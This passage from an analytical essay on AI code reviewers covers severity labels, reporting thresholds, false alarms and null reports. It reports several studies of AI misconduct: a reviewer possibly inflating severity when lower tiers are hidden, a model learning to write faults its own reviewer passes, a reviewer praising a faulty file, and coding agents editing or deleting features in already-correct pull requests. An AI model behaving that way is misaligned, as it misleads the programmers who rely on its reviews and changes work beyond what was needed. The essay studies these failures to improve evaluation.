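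A team that blocked changes labelled "potential issue" would probably block some agents' changes more often than others'. The study can't show whether that would be fair, because some agents may actually make more mistakes. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest giving reviewers equivalent changes from known models, without revealing which model wrote each one, and measuring how well the severity labels match the faults.

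The number of comments varied too. Amazon Q, Amazon's coding agent, averaged 8.08 comments on its own pull requests and 4.94 on those by other products. The gap came mostly from a few pull requests with very many comments, and the two sets of changes were again not matched. Even so, a reviewer that comments more has more chances to block under a rule that blocks on any High finding.

Trębacz and colleagues found that authors changed the code after 46 percent of the comments OpenAI's reviewer left on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and after 53 percent of its comments on pull requests written by people. A code change doesn't prove that the comment or its label was correct.

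### Severity and confidence

A reviewer can be unsure about a catastrophic fault and certain about a trivial one, so Codex's format has separate fields for priority and confidence. According to the guide on Mintlify, a finding with a confidence of at least 0.9 is almost certainly real, and one below 0.5 may be a false alarm. If the blocking rule uses only priority, a P0 finding with a confidence of 0.3 blocks a change just as one at 0.95 would.

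Mintlify also hosts the documentation for a review tool that uses both confidence and severity. A team can set it to discard low-confidence findings, then fail the check if any remaining finding is of high severity. However, the confidence filter never discards findings whose confidence field is blank. The filter also helps only if the stated confidence predicts whether a finding is correct. A team can check this by counting how many findings with a confidence of about 0.9 turn out to be correct.

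Some instructions combine severity and confidence. Trębacz and colleagues could favour precision over recall by telling their reviewer to report only "the most critical and certain breaking issues". That may be a good way to reduce noise, but it drops serious issues that are uncertain as well as trivial ones that are certain. Flutter's scale has a similar ambiguity. A Critical issue "will cause" a disaster, while a High one "could cause" significant problems. A suspected data-corruption bug could reasonably get either label. "Could" might mean that the model is uncertain or that a real fault only shows up under rare conditions, and a programmer reading the label can't tell which.

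The same label can also mean different things in different tools. In OpenAI's security plugin for Codex, P0 is the most exploitable confirmed finding in a set of results, or the most pressing one among those that still need review. P0 is a rank within each group, so every group with findings has one, even if they are all minor. A team that copied a "block on P0" rule from ordinary code review would block a change whenever the plugin confirmed any finding.

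### Do labels rise when only high ones appear?

If a reviewer posts only P0 and P1 findings, people can get a less serious problem posted by labeling it P1. They already do this when they follow OpenAI's advice to treat documentation typos as P1. The label doesn't make the typos more harmful, but a rule that blocks on P1 findings would now block a change because of a single typo.

A model might raise its severity labels for the same reason if its prompt says that nobody will see the lower tiers. The guide on Mintlify includes an instruction not to exaggerate severity, but no results on whether it works. Neither Srikanth nor Selvanayagam and Ghaleb tested for this inflation.

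A better test of whether the prompt changes severity labels would run the same model on the same changes under the old and new prompts, then compare the labels of the findings that appear in both. It would also need repeated runs of each prompt, since a model may label the same fault differently from one run to the next. Comparing only the share of High findings would not be enough, because that share can rise without any label changing. Suppose a reviewer normally reports 20 findings, 4 of them High. If it is told to report only serious problems and drops 12 of the lesser ones, the share of High findings rises from 20 to 50 percent.

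A team can also avoid giving the model this reason to inflate severity by asking it to report every finding on the full scale, then using a separate program to hide the lower tiers. The model then can't learn from the prompt which labels a programmer will see.

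## Where should the blocking threshold lie?

Teams have to decide how serious and certain a finding must be before a programmer sees it, and how much higher the threshold should be for blocking a change. Trębacz and colleagues approach the first decision by weighing the downsides, and the same reasoning extends to the second.

### The break-even probability

They value a finding at *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*, where *p* is the probability that it is correct, *S* the saving if it is, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the damage from a false alarm. Someone has to check every finding, so *F* covers only further harm, such as a needless edit or lost trust in the reviewer.

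Showing the finding pays when this value is above zero. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *p*(*S* + *F*) > *V* + *F*, so the break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{V + F}{S + F}$$

Suppose checking a finding takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A fault that would waste 100 minutes if missed is worth reporting if the chance that it is real exceeds 15/110, or 14 percent. For a fault that would waste 10 minutes, the chance must exceed 15/20, or 75 percent. A severe finding is therefore worth reporting at much lower confidence than a minor one. If a fault would waste no more time than the check takes, the finding isn't worth reporting even when it is certainly correct.

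Real checking times vary a lot. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) studied warnings from static analysers, programs that look for bugs without running the code. Reviewers took about 10 minutes to validate a warning, but about 3 when a language model had explained it. The table shows the break-even probability for those two times and for the 5 minutes assumed above, with *F* still at 10 minutes.

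| Cost of the fault if missed | 3-minute check | 5-minute check | 10-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 65% | 75% | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| 100 minutes | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| 1,000 minutes | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Good explanations make the most difference for minor faults and may not help with the hardest comments. In a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz recalled dismissing a comment as wrong and finding out only after an hour's work that it was right. If every check took an hour, a 100-minute fault would be worth reporting only if it were more than 64 percent likely to be real.

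A single confidence threshold for all findings doesn't fit this calculation. A review plugin from Anthropic for its coding agent, Claude Code, scores its confidence in each finding from 0 to 100 and by default posts only findings that score 80 or more. If the scores were probabilities, a threshold of 80 percent would suit faults worth about 9 minutes, given a 5-minute check and 10 minutes of damage from a false alarm. With the same 5-minute check, it would suit a 100-minute fault only if each false alarm did more than six hours of damage. A team that uses Codex could require high confidence for P3 findings and much lower confidence for P0s.

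The formula should use the real probability that a finding is correct rather than the model's stated confidence. If only 40 percent of findings with a stated confidence of 0.8 turn out to be correct, a team should use 0.4.

### From a comment to a block

A false block wastes more time than a false comment, because the author has to wait for somebody to override it. If this raises *F* from 10 minutes to 60, the break-even probability for a 100-minute fault rises from 14 to 41 percent.

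But that figure compares blocking with silence, and a team can also post the finding as a comment. Blocking helps only when the author would not have fixed the fault after a comment alone. If *a* is the share of real faults that authors would fix anyway, and *F*<sub>c</sub> and *F*<sub>b</sub> are the damage from a false comment and a false block, then blocking is better than commenting when

$$p > \frac{F_b - F_c}{(1-a)S + F_b - F_c}$$

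This assumes that the author checks the finding in both cases. If authors would fix half of the 100-minute faults after a comment, blocking saves an average of 50 minutes more than commenting when the finding is correct, and takes 50 extra minutes when it is false. Blocking therefore saves time on average only if the finding is more than 50 percent likely to be correct. For a 1,000-minute fault, the same assumptions give a threshold of 9 percent. A reviewer should comment on a possible 100-minute fault when the chance that it is real is between 14 and 50 percent, and block when the chance is higher.

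Augment Code, a company that sells AI coding tools, also recommends different settings for reviewers that block merges and reviewers that only comment. Each false alarm from a blocking reviewer stops a merge until a person overrides it, so whether a team keeps the gate on depends on its precision. When the reviewer only comments, people can skim past its mistakes, and missed defects matter more. OpenAI's reviewer only comments, yet Trębacz and colleagues still put precision first. The disagreement is partly about whether people can skim past a wrong comment, since one that takes an hour to judge takes up that time even if it blocks nothing.

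### OpenAI's evidence

Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer with a range of guidelines, from reporting only serious faults it was sure of to reporting everything it could find. The restrictive guidelines raised precision and lowered recall, while the broad ones did the reverse. A change in response bias would produce the same pattern, because the reviewer would report more or fewer faults without getting better at telling real faults from false ones.

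Some other changes improved both precision and recall. GPT-5 improved on both when it had repository access and could execute code, and training specifically for code review improved the results further. GPT-5.1-Codex, a later coding model, had higher precision and recall than GPT-5.

Part of this evidence comes from software engineers whom OpenAI hired to rate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, given only the diff, made many high-impact comments but also many false ones. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained to make fewer low-value comments, was less likely to be wrong or to raise an unimportant issue. Trębacz said in the talk that even experienced engineers struggle to judge comments on code they don't maintain, so these ratings also contain errors.

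More computing time can also reduce false alarms. The researchers tested the reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed, varying how much text it could generate for each change. It still found a large share of the severe issues when limited to a small fraction of the text the model that wrote the code had generated. Raising the limit mostly made its confidence more accurate and its false alarms rarer. Recall dropped faster on model-written code as the limit was lowered. The test included only known issues, so it couldn't show whether any new findings were correct.

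In use, the reviewer comments on 36 percent of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Across OpenAI's own engineering work, authors edit the code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. More than 80 percent of reactions to its comments are positive.

We can roughly estimate how much time a correct comment must save if we assume that every comment that led to an edit was correct. Suppose each comment takes 5 minutes to check and each false alarm wastes another 10. On Codex's changes, 46 percent of comments led to an edit, so the comments would break even if catching a real fault saved about 23 minutes on average. On human-written changes, the share was 53 percent, and about 18 minutes would be enough. Many bugs take far longer than that to fix after release, so by this estimate the reviewer could comment more often.

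OpenAI is reporting on its own product, so it has an interest in favourable results. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, which could let it learn to write faults that the reviewer passes. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing the reviewer's results on Codex-written and human-written changes, and judge it similarly effective on both. But edits made after the reviewer's comments can't reveal faults it never mentioned.

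### When people trust a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Trębacz said in the talk that some people had already started to rely on the reviewer this way. OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that later need a bug fix, which suggests that the reviewer still does more good than harm.

Over-reliance matters for the threshold because the formula includes no penalty for silence. A programmer who takes silence as approval may look less carefully and miss a fault they would otherwise have noticed. Suppose that people alone catch 40 percent of defects and a quiet reviewer independently catches 25 percent. Together they catch 55 percent. If people then relax and catch only 10 percent, the total falls to about 33 percent, less than the 40 percent they would catch without a reviewer.

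Praise for faulty work could make this worse. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at reviews of agent instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a project. One file referred to a directory that didn't exist. A human reviewer objected, but the AI agent OpenCode praised the file for describing the folder structure correctly. The researchers checked this single example by hand and give no rate for such errors. OpenCode and Claude each raised fewer than 4 percent of the concerns that human reviewers had raised about these files, so a lack of objections from either was very weak evidence that a file was sound.

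### Why training can use a more sensitive checker

OpenAI also uses automatic checks while it trains models to write code. Trębacz and colleagues prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible there, even if that means more false alarms, because no programmer has to read each objection. If checking took no time and a false alarm did as much harm as losing 1 minute, a 10-minute fault would be worth flagging at a 9 percent chance of being real, rather than the 75 percent calculated for a human reader.

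The training check can also use the full task instructions, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. Wrong guesses cause false alarms, so the same suspicion is more likely to be correct in training.

False alarms in training still do some damage. A model trained against an over-sensitive checker may learn to write overcautious or stilted code, because such code avoids objections. Trębacz and colleagues think one checker used for both training and deployed review could fail at both, so they train the deployed reviewer as a separate task.

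### How developers responded to CodeRabbit

The strongest public evidence on false alarms comes from *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers' replies to CodeRabbit on 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers rejected 56.3 percent of the comments they replied to. The most common reason, in 43.3 percent of rejections, was that CodeRabbit had reported a problem that didn't exist.

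The first percentage is a share of the 31,073 comments with replies, and the second is a share of the 17,500 that developers rejected. False positives therefore made up 24.4 percent of the comments with replies.

| Developer's response | Comments | Share of rejections | Share of comments with replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 11,297 | – | 36.4% |
| Led to a discussion | 2,276 | – | 7.3% |
| Rejected: false positive | 7,570 | 43.3% | 24.4% |
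| Rejected: deliberate design choice | 4,141 | 23.7% | 13.3% |
| Rejected: personal preference | 3,204 | 18.3% | 10.3% |
| Rejected: out of scope | 1,763 | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| Rejected: redundant | 822 | 4.7% | 2.6% |

The paper's discussion mistakenly describes 58.0 percent of reviews as rejected for being invalid, a category that covers false positives, redundant suggestions and comments outside the scope of the change. The paper's table shows that the figure is 58.0 percent of rejections, or about a third of the comments with replies.

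CodeRabbit made 332,693 comments on these projects, and the study leaves out the 91 percent that nobody answered. Some developers may have fixed the code without replying, and others may have ignored a bad comment, so the rejection rate for all comments could be higher or lower. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark less than 1 percent of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. That figure is a share of all findings, including any that nobody marked. Counted the same way, CodeRabbit's known false positives would be 2.3 percent of its comments, so the gap between the two reviewers may be much smaller than the gap between 1 percent and 43 percent.

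Lin and colleagues sorted 297 comments by hand and used GPT-5.1 for the rest. Its labels agreed fairly well with theirs (0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they prompted it to choose "rejected" for any reply that neither accepted the suggestion nor called in another person, so a developer who asked CodeRabbit a question would count as rejecting its comment, which probably inflates the number of rejections. The rejection rate fell by about half a percentage point a month over the two years, and newer models may well do better.

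A severity threshold would not have removed all of these false alarms. In one case, CodeRabbit labeled a suspected infinite loop "Critical", although the server already controlled when the loop stopped. About 43 percent of the false alarms came from misreading the code under review, and another 43 percent from misunderstanding how the wider system worked.

Lin and colleagues also tried to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a program could hide them. Their best small model caught 87 percent of the rejected comments, and 68 percent of the comments it flagged had been rejected. If developers rejected the test comments at the overall rate of 56 percent, the filter would also have hidden about half of the comments they didn't reject.

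The study shows that false alarms can be common enough to matter, and Zeng and colleagues likewise conclude that invalid alerts overwhelm developers and limit the use of current tools. But the study measures how often developers reject comments, not how much time or trust they lose to each false alarm, so a team still has to estimate *F* for itself.

### The case for recall

Security reviewers often give missed defects more weight, because an attacker needs only one undetected flaw. Pellew and Raza (2026), in *RealVuln*, argue for a score called *F*<sub>3</sub>, which combines precision and recall but gives recall nine times the weight. In terms of counts, it is

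$$F_3 = \frac{10\,TP}{10\,TP + 9\,FN + FP}$$

where *TP* is the number of vulnerabilities that a scanner finds, *FN* the number it misses and *FP* the number of false alarms. The more common *F*<sub>1</sub> score weights precision and recall equally. Pellew and Raza give the example of a scanner that finds 90 percent of vulnerabilities with 30 percent precision, and another that finds 40 percent with 90 percent precision. The first wins under *F*<sub>3</sub>, by 75 to 42, but the second wins under *F*<sub>1</sub>, by 55 to 45.

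The choice of score also changes which tool wins Pellew and Raza's test on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications. Under *F*<sub>3</sub>, the specialised scanner Kolega.Dev led with 73.0, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 51.7. Under *F*<sub>1</sub>, Claude led with 60.9 to Kolega.Dev's 52.4. Pellew and Raza disclose that they make Kolega.Dev, and they have published their data and scoring code so that others can check the results. The applications contain an average of 26 known vulnerabilities each, so precision would probably be lower on ordinary code.

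Pellew and Raza accept that equal weights may suit scanning during development, where noisy alerts erode trust. They recommend extra weight on recall for production systems, compliance audits and regulated industries. This narrows their disagreement with OpenAI, since most pull-request review happens during development. They also say that developers stop trusting tools with false positive rates above roughly 30 percent, but they call this a usability concern rather than a security one. They argue that a tool with 90 percent recall and that many false positives still protects more code than a quiet one with 25 percent recall. If people act on all of the quiet tool's correct findings, this is true as long as they act on at least 28 percent of the noisy tool's.

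Higher recall can require a lot of extra checking. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) compares methods for finding vulnerabilities. A security researcher would have to read at most 310 findings to get all 39 vulnerabilities that the method Creed can find, or about 8 findings per vulnerability. VulTrial requires the fewest findings per vulnerability, 3.3, but finds only 21 vulnerabilities. Moving from VulTrial to Creed therefore adds about 240 findings and 18 vulnerabilities, or roughly 13 findings for each extra vulnerability. If each finding took 10 minutes to check, each extra vulnerability would take a little over two hours, which is probably worth the time for a serious security hole.

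Some of those extra findings are real vulnerabilities. In a manual check of 50 top-ranked findings, the researchers confirmed 37 as real, including 14 vulnerabilities that the test hadn't listed. Each extra vulnerability found may therefore come with fewer false alarms than the test counted.

The same comparison works for whole verdicts. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o to explain its answers on one set of short Python problems, it accepted 0 faulty programs instead of 19, but rejected 451 correct programs instead of 184. The stricter prompt added about 14 wrongful rejections for each missed defect it prevented, so it is worth using only if a missed defect does more than 14 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. Jin and Chen conclude that the best prompt depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and that stricter prompts suit teams that can't accept faulty code.

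False alarms also do less harm if another program checks them first. In *Deep Code Review*, an Augment Code guide, Galstian (2026) argues that precision matters most when people read every comment. If a coding agent reads the findings first, false alarms take up less human time, but a missed bug still reaches users. This is a reasonable argument for a generous first pass if the agent can tell real findings from false ones. Otherwise, it may edit sound code to fix problems that don't exist, which would increase *F*.

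Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* similarly suggests asking for every finding with a confidence and a severity, then filtering in a separate step. A model told to "be conservative" may follow the instruction so faithfully that it leaves bugs it has found out of the report. Precision usually rises, but recall can fall even if the model has become better at finding bugs. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* repeats the advice for a newer model and claims that the model's additional findings are mostly real. If so, a generous first pass now leaves fewer false findings to filter out than it did with older models.

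A separate filter can apply the break-even calculation to each finding, and a team can change the threshold without running the review again. Any real findings the filter wrongly removes will reduce the extra recall. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), written by the makers of the reviewer of the same name, describes a filter that removes only comments that the diff directly contradicts. With various models, the reviewer had a precision of 25 to 38 percent and a recall of 12 to 20 percent against 1,505 reference comments. Claude Code, running on two of the models, had a higher recall of 23 to 29 percent but a precision of only 7 to 8 percent. With the same 5-minute check and 10 minutes of damage, OpenCodeReview's findings would break even if the average real fault caused 30 to 50 minutes of damage, while Claude Code's would need an average of about three hours or more.

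## Does permission to report no problems lead a model to do so?

Permission to report no problems is meant to keep a reviewer from inventing findings, whereas thresholds and filters act on findings it has already produced. The permission takes one sentence to write, but its effect is hard to measure from published tests because most of them include no sound work or change several instructions at once.

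### How prompts and tests provide for a null report

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to check a diff for bugs and return its comments as a JSON array, a list that other programs can read. The prompt includes the line "If no issues found, return an empty array". This line allows the model to report no problems, but a team could include it only to keep the output readable for the program that processes it, which would fail if the model replied in prose.

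A test's scoring can also reward a reviewer for reporting no problems. *Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each test item a checklist of points that a good review should cover. Each of its five programming languages has 450 changes with known problems and 50 clean ones, and the checklist for a clean change has one entry, "No comment." Every item counts equally, so a reviewer that objects to all the clean changes loses only a tenth of the available score. It could make up for that by covering about 11 percentage points more of the checklists for the other changes. The score therefore gives a team only a weak reason to prefer models that can stay silent on clean changes.

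An explicit statement such as "No comment." distinguishes a review that found no problems from one that failed. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, had GitHub's Copilot review a set of pull requests several times each. Copilot repeatedly failed on one of them, and later requests produced no review at all. A script that only counts comments would find none and could treat that pull request as clean.

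### A prompt that discourages empty lists

Pereira and colleagues compared their one-pass reviewer with one that drafts a review and then revises it, a technique called Reflexion. The revision prompt also allows an empty list, but only "if you're absolutely certain no bugs exist". The two prompts differ in several other ways.

| | One-pass prompt | Revision prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | None stated | The earlier review probably missed important bugs |
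| Doubtful issues | No rule | Keep them |
| Empty list | Allowed if the model finds no issues | Allowed only with absolute certainty |
| Content of a comment | A clear description of the issue | What breaks, why, and how to fix it |
| Material | The diff and its description | The diff and the earlier review |

Taken literally, the certainty condition would rule out an empty list for almost any change. Suppose a reviewer considers ten independent possible faults and is 98 percent sure that each one is absent. It can then be only 82 percent sure that all ten are absent, so it isn't allowed to return an empty list, even though each fault is usually too unlikely to be worth reporting. The prompt doesn't allow an intermediate answer such as "probably sound", so the model must either break the rule or report something it doubts.

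The drafting prompt for the same reviewer applies nearly the opposite rule. It asks the model to report only bugs that it is confident are real, whereas in the revision the model must be certain before staying silent.

### Two versions of one experiment

Both versions use the 174 pull requests described earlier, each with one known bug. A judging model marks a comment as noise if it is not useful.

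In the March 2026 version of their paper, Pereira and colleagues reported that the revising reviewer found more of the known bugs than the one-pass reviewer, but a larger share of its comments were noise. In the November version, they reported that revision improved both detection and usefulness for all four models they tested.

| Version | Judge | Model | Bugs found, one pass | Bugs found, revised | Useful, one pass | Useful, revised |
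|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 32.8% | 83.6% | 66.1% |
| March | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | 18.4% | 27.6% | 74.3% | 47.7% |
| November | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | 26.4% | 32.2% | 81.7% | 89.5% |
| November | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | 21.3% | 28.2% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| November | Mean of three | GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
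| November | Mean of three | GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| November | Mean of three | Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| November | Mean of three | GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 53.3% | 61.2% |

GPT-5.2's November gain in detection is not statistically significant under any of the three judges. The larger puzzle is why revision lowered usefulness in March but raised it in November.

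A change in the judge's instructions is one possible cause. The November prompt tells the judge to call a comment noise only if it is annoying or unhelpful, and otherwise to count it as valid. The March prompt has no such clause. Instructions like this can change the scores a lot. When Pereira and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a stricter judging prompt in November, the measured usefulness of the same GPT-5.2 one-pass comments dropped from 81.7 to 38.2 percent.

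But a more generous judge should have raised the scores of both reviewers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge in both versions, the usefulness score of GPT-5.2's one-pass comments barely changed between March and November, while the score of its revised reviews rose by 23 points. GPT-5-mini shows the same pattern. The November result also doesn't depend on the generous clause, because GPT-5.2's revised reviews scored higher on usefulness under every combination of three judges and three judging prompts.

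The reviews themselves probably changed. The recall and precision in the March paper imply that GPT-5.2 produced about 1,100 comments after revision, unless several comments often identified the same bug, while the November paper gives a total of about 1,600. The bug labels also changed slightly, with the share classed as errors in the program's structure or logic rising from 79.9 to 82.8 percent. Neither paper gives the number of revision rounds, and the March paper prints the revision prompt with one sentence cut short, so the harness (the program that runs the model) may have changed too. Pereira and colleagues do not explain the reversal.

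The condition on empty lists is the same in both versions, so it can't by itself explain why usefulness fell in March. Pereira and colleagues suggested then that the smaller model may have responded with noise because it couldn't disagree when the prompt implied that more bugs existed. That is plausible, but the November results for the same model no longer show the drop.

Neither version shows how often a model uses the permission. Pereira and colleagues don't report how many lists were empty, and any empty list would count as a miss in their test because every pull request contains a known bug.

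### Silence also depends on the harness

In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in different harnesses on 200 pull requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.72 comments per patch (a piece of the diff) when it received the diff with the pull request's title and description. When it ran inside Claude Code and could choose which other files to read, it averaged 0.09, so at least 91 percent of patches drew no comment.

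Reporting no problems was usually correct in this test. The recall and precision figures imply roughly 4,300 patches, and the researchers list 1,505 known problems, so at least about two-thirds of the patches have none. Inside Claude Code, Claude's precision rose from 8.7 to 39.9 percent, but its recall fell from 42.9 to 10.1 percent, so it also missed most of the real problems.

GPT-5.2 commented almost as rarely in the same harness, dropping from 2.35 to 0.11 comments per patch, but with much less benefit. Its precision rose only from 7.0 to 9.9 percent, while its recall fell from 47.1 to 3.0 percent. A reviewer can therefore submit many more null reports without getting much better at choosing when to do so. The harnesses differ in the tools and context they give the model, so these results don't measure the effect of permission to report no problems.

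### When agents have to fix sound code

Wynter tested coding agents on five pull requests that needed no repair. The agents ran in Claude Code with one of three Claude models, and each model worked on each pull request five times. Wynter instructed them to review the changes against the project's conventions and structure, fix any problems the pull request introduced, keep the change minimal, and then commit and push it.

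| Model working alone | Left the code alone | Edited the code | Removed the new feature | Mean lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 25 of 25 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 21.6 |

The agents edited sound code in 64 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model. Fable edited the code in 80 percent of its runs and removed the feature that the pull request had added in the other five, so it intervened in every run. Wynter did not count changes to tests or comments as edits.

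The words "fix any problems" leave open that there are none, whereas "fix the problems" would presuppose that some exist. But the rest of the instruction asks for a commit, and an agent that finds nothing wrong has nothing to commit. As Wynter describes it, the instruction doesn't cover that case. Wynter suggests that the agents took the request to review and fix as a sign that problems existed.

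The agents may also have made changes that they regarded as improvements. A correct pull request here is one without a planted defect, and a model that compares code with a project's conventions can nearly always find something to adjust. The agents also couldn't compile the code or run tests, so they had no direct way to confirm that it already worked.

Wynter also had the agents fix the findings of CodeAssure, a commercial checker. CodeAssure reported nothing actionable on the five correct pull requests, and the agents left the code unchanged in all 75 runs. The contrast with agents working alone is striking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a null report, because those agents had a broad review to do, while agents with the checker had only to fix its findings. Wynter acknowledges this difference but did not test both groups with the same review instruction.

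The 75 runs also cover only five changes. A checker that raised a false finding on 45 percent of sound changes would still have a 5 percent chance of reporting nothing on any of the five. Wynter's company makes CodeAssure, so an independent test on a larger set of sound changes would be especially useful.

When the outside reviewer did have comments, the agents acted on them, even when they were false alarms. Given reviews from GitHub's Copilot, Haiku and Sonnet each made unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs on pull requests that were already correct.

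An agent that stops when a checker has no more findings can also stop too early. One defective pull request in Wynter's study left out a value that four calls to a function needed, but CodeAssure reported only one of the calls. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, and the checker then reported nothing else. Without the checker, Haiku repaired all four calls every time. People may rely too much on a clean review in a similar way.

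### Judges with nothing to choose between

Two identical texts can't differ in quality, whereas a clean pull request may contain a defect that nobody has noticed. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) therefore used identical texts to test models that compare answers. A judge could pick either text or declare a tie, which is equivalent to a null report. The paper calls a preference between identical texts "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in darkness.

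Such preferences were rare for ordinary text. The test used 102 answers from a public benchmark and two versions of the instructions, one neutral and one strict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b picked a winner twice under the neutral instructions and never under the strict ones, while three Qwen models always declared a tie. An older model, Llama-3.1-8B, declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary text in an earlier test but picked a winner in all 80 comparisons where both texts were blank.

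Blank texts are an odd case that a system could reject before judging. Answers that differ in wording but not in quality are closer to ordinary review work. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs in which both answers met the same requirements, and showed Llama each pair in both orders. Llama could recognise identical text, but it never declared a tie between these differently worded answers. In 58 of the 60 pairs, it picked the answer in the same position both times.

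Newer models did well on a similar test with code. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 pairs of programs that differed in form but gave the same output for every input in a fixed range. All three models they tested declared a tie on every pair, in both orders and under both sets of instructions. The models also picked the correct program over a faulty one at least 95 percent of the time. These results show that a model can use a null option reliably and still find real differences. However, the programs came from eight simple templates, so the models might not recognise a large, correct change as readily.

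Stricter instructions sometimes led Qwen2.5-32B to report a tie when one answer was better. The model compared a better answer with a worse one 204 times under each set of instructions.

| Instructions | Correct choice | Wrong choice | Tie | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 168 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict | 120 | 16 | 67 | 1 |

The strict instructions removed 19 wrong choices and 48 correct ones. The judge's remaining choices were 88 percent correct, up from 83 percent, but there were far fewer of them. With gpt-oss-120b, the strict instructions added only three ties, so the effect depends heavily on the model. The judges could declare a tie under either set of instructions, so the comparison measures the effect of requiring more reason to pick a winner, not the effect of first allowing ties.

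### Testing the permission alone

None of these comparisons adds or removes only the sentence that permits the model to report no problems. They all involve code or pairs of answers, so they provide no direct evidence about checking proofs or reviewing papers.

A direct test would run the same model on the same clean and defective items with and without the sentence, and count the empty reviews. If the permission cut false alarms from 30 to 20 percent of clean changes, an experimenter would need about 290 clean changes per prompt for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 33 to 25 percent would take about 500 defective changes per prompt. These figures assume that the results under the two prompts are independent, and using the same changes under both would probably reduce the number needed. The benchmark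 by Zeng and colleagues is large enough, with 500 pull requests of each kind, but Wynter's five clean pull requests are too few.

The test should also include a prompt that neither asks for problems nor mentions null reports, such as one that asks whether a change is ready to merge. If this prompt produced as many null reports as the one that explicitly permits them, asking for problems would be the likely cause of the false alarms, and a team could remove that request instead of adding a sentence to counter it.

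### What a null report is worth

A null report is useful to a team only if it makes a defect less likely. With π again as the share of changes that are defective, and *H* and *FA* as the hit and false-alarm rates, the chance of a defect after a null report is

$$P(\text{defective} \mid \text{null report}) = \frac{\pi(1-H)}{\pi(1-H) + (1-\pi)(1-FA)}$$

Suppose that 20 percent of changes are defective. The best systems in the November version of CR-Bench found about 33 percent of known bugs. They had no clean items to review, so the 30 percent false-alarm rate used here is an assumption. Out of 1,000 changes, a reviewer with these rates would report no problems in 134 of the 200 defective ones and 560 of the 800 sound ones. A change with no reported problems would then have a 19.3 percent chance of being defective (134 out of 694), less than one percentage point below the original 20 percent.

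Requesting more reviews would not help much. Even if such a reviewer reported no problems in ten independent reviews, there would still be a 14 percent chance of a defect. Ten runs of the same model are also not independent, because the model tends to miss the same defects each time.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer raises objections, correct or false, to only 33 percent of defective changes. A real reviewer may miss a defect but raise a false objection to the same change, and then it won't submit a null report. If false objections are equally likely on defective and defect-free changes, and independent of whether the reviewer finds the defect, it submits null reports on 47 percent of defective changes instead of 67 percent. The chance of a defect after a null report is then 14 percent.

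On the same assumption, a null report is stronger evidence against high-severity defects than against medium-severity ones. After revision, GPT-5.2 found 45.8 percent of high-severity bugs in the November test and 27.0 percent of medium-severity ones. If a defect initially has a 20 percent chance of being present, a null report would lower that chance to about 12 percent for a high-severity defect and 15 percent for a medium-severity one.

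The value of a null report also depends on how readily the reviewer objects. The table applies the formula to the three hypothetical reviewers used earlier to explain *d'*, again assuming that 20 percent of changes are defective.

| Reviewer | *d'* | *H* | *FA* | Changes with a null report | Chance of a defect after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 64% | 5% | 83% | 8.7% |
| Strict | 2 | 93% | 30% | 57% | 2.4% |
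| Better | 3 | 91% | 5% | 78% | 2.3% |

The lenient and strict reviewers are equally good at telling sound work from defective work, but a defect is more than three times as likely after a null report from the lenient reviewer as after one from the strict reviewer. If permission to report nothing only makes a reviewer more reluctant to object, it will produce more null reports, and each will be weaker evidence that the work is sound. Null reports can become both more common and more trustworthy only if the permission removes mostly invented objections and leaves the real ones.

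A team can't check this by counting how many null reports are right. If only 2 percent of changes are defective, the reviewer with 33 percent detection and 30 percent false alarms would be right in 98 percent of its null reports because so few changes have defects.

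## What happens when every objection must carry evidence?

Reviewers may have to support each objection with a written reason, a pointer to the line or requirement at issue, or a test that someone can run. Asking models for written reasons has often made them reject more work that is sound, whereas running tests has removed many false alarms.

### Three kinds of evidence

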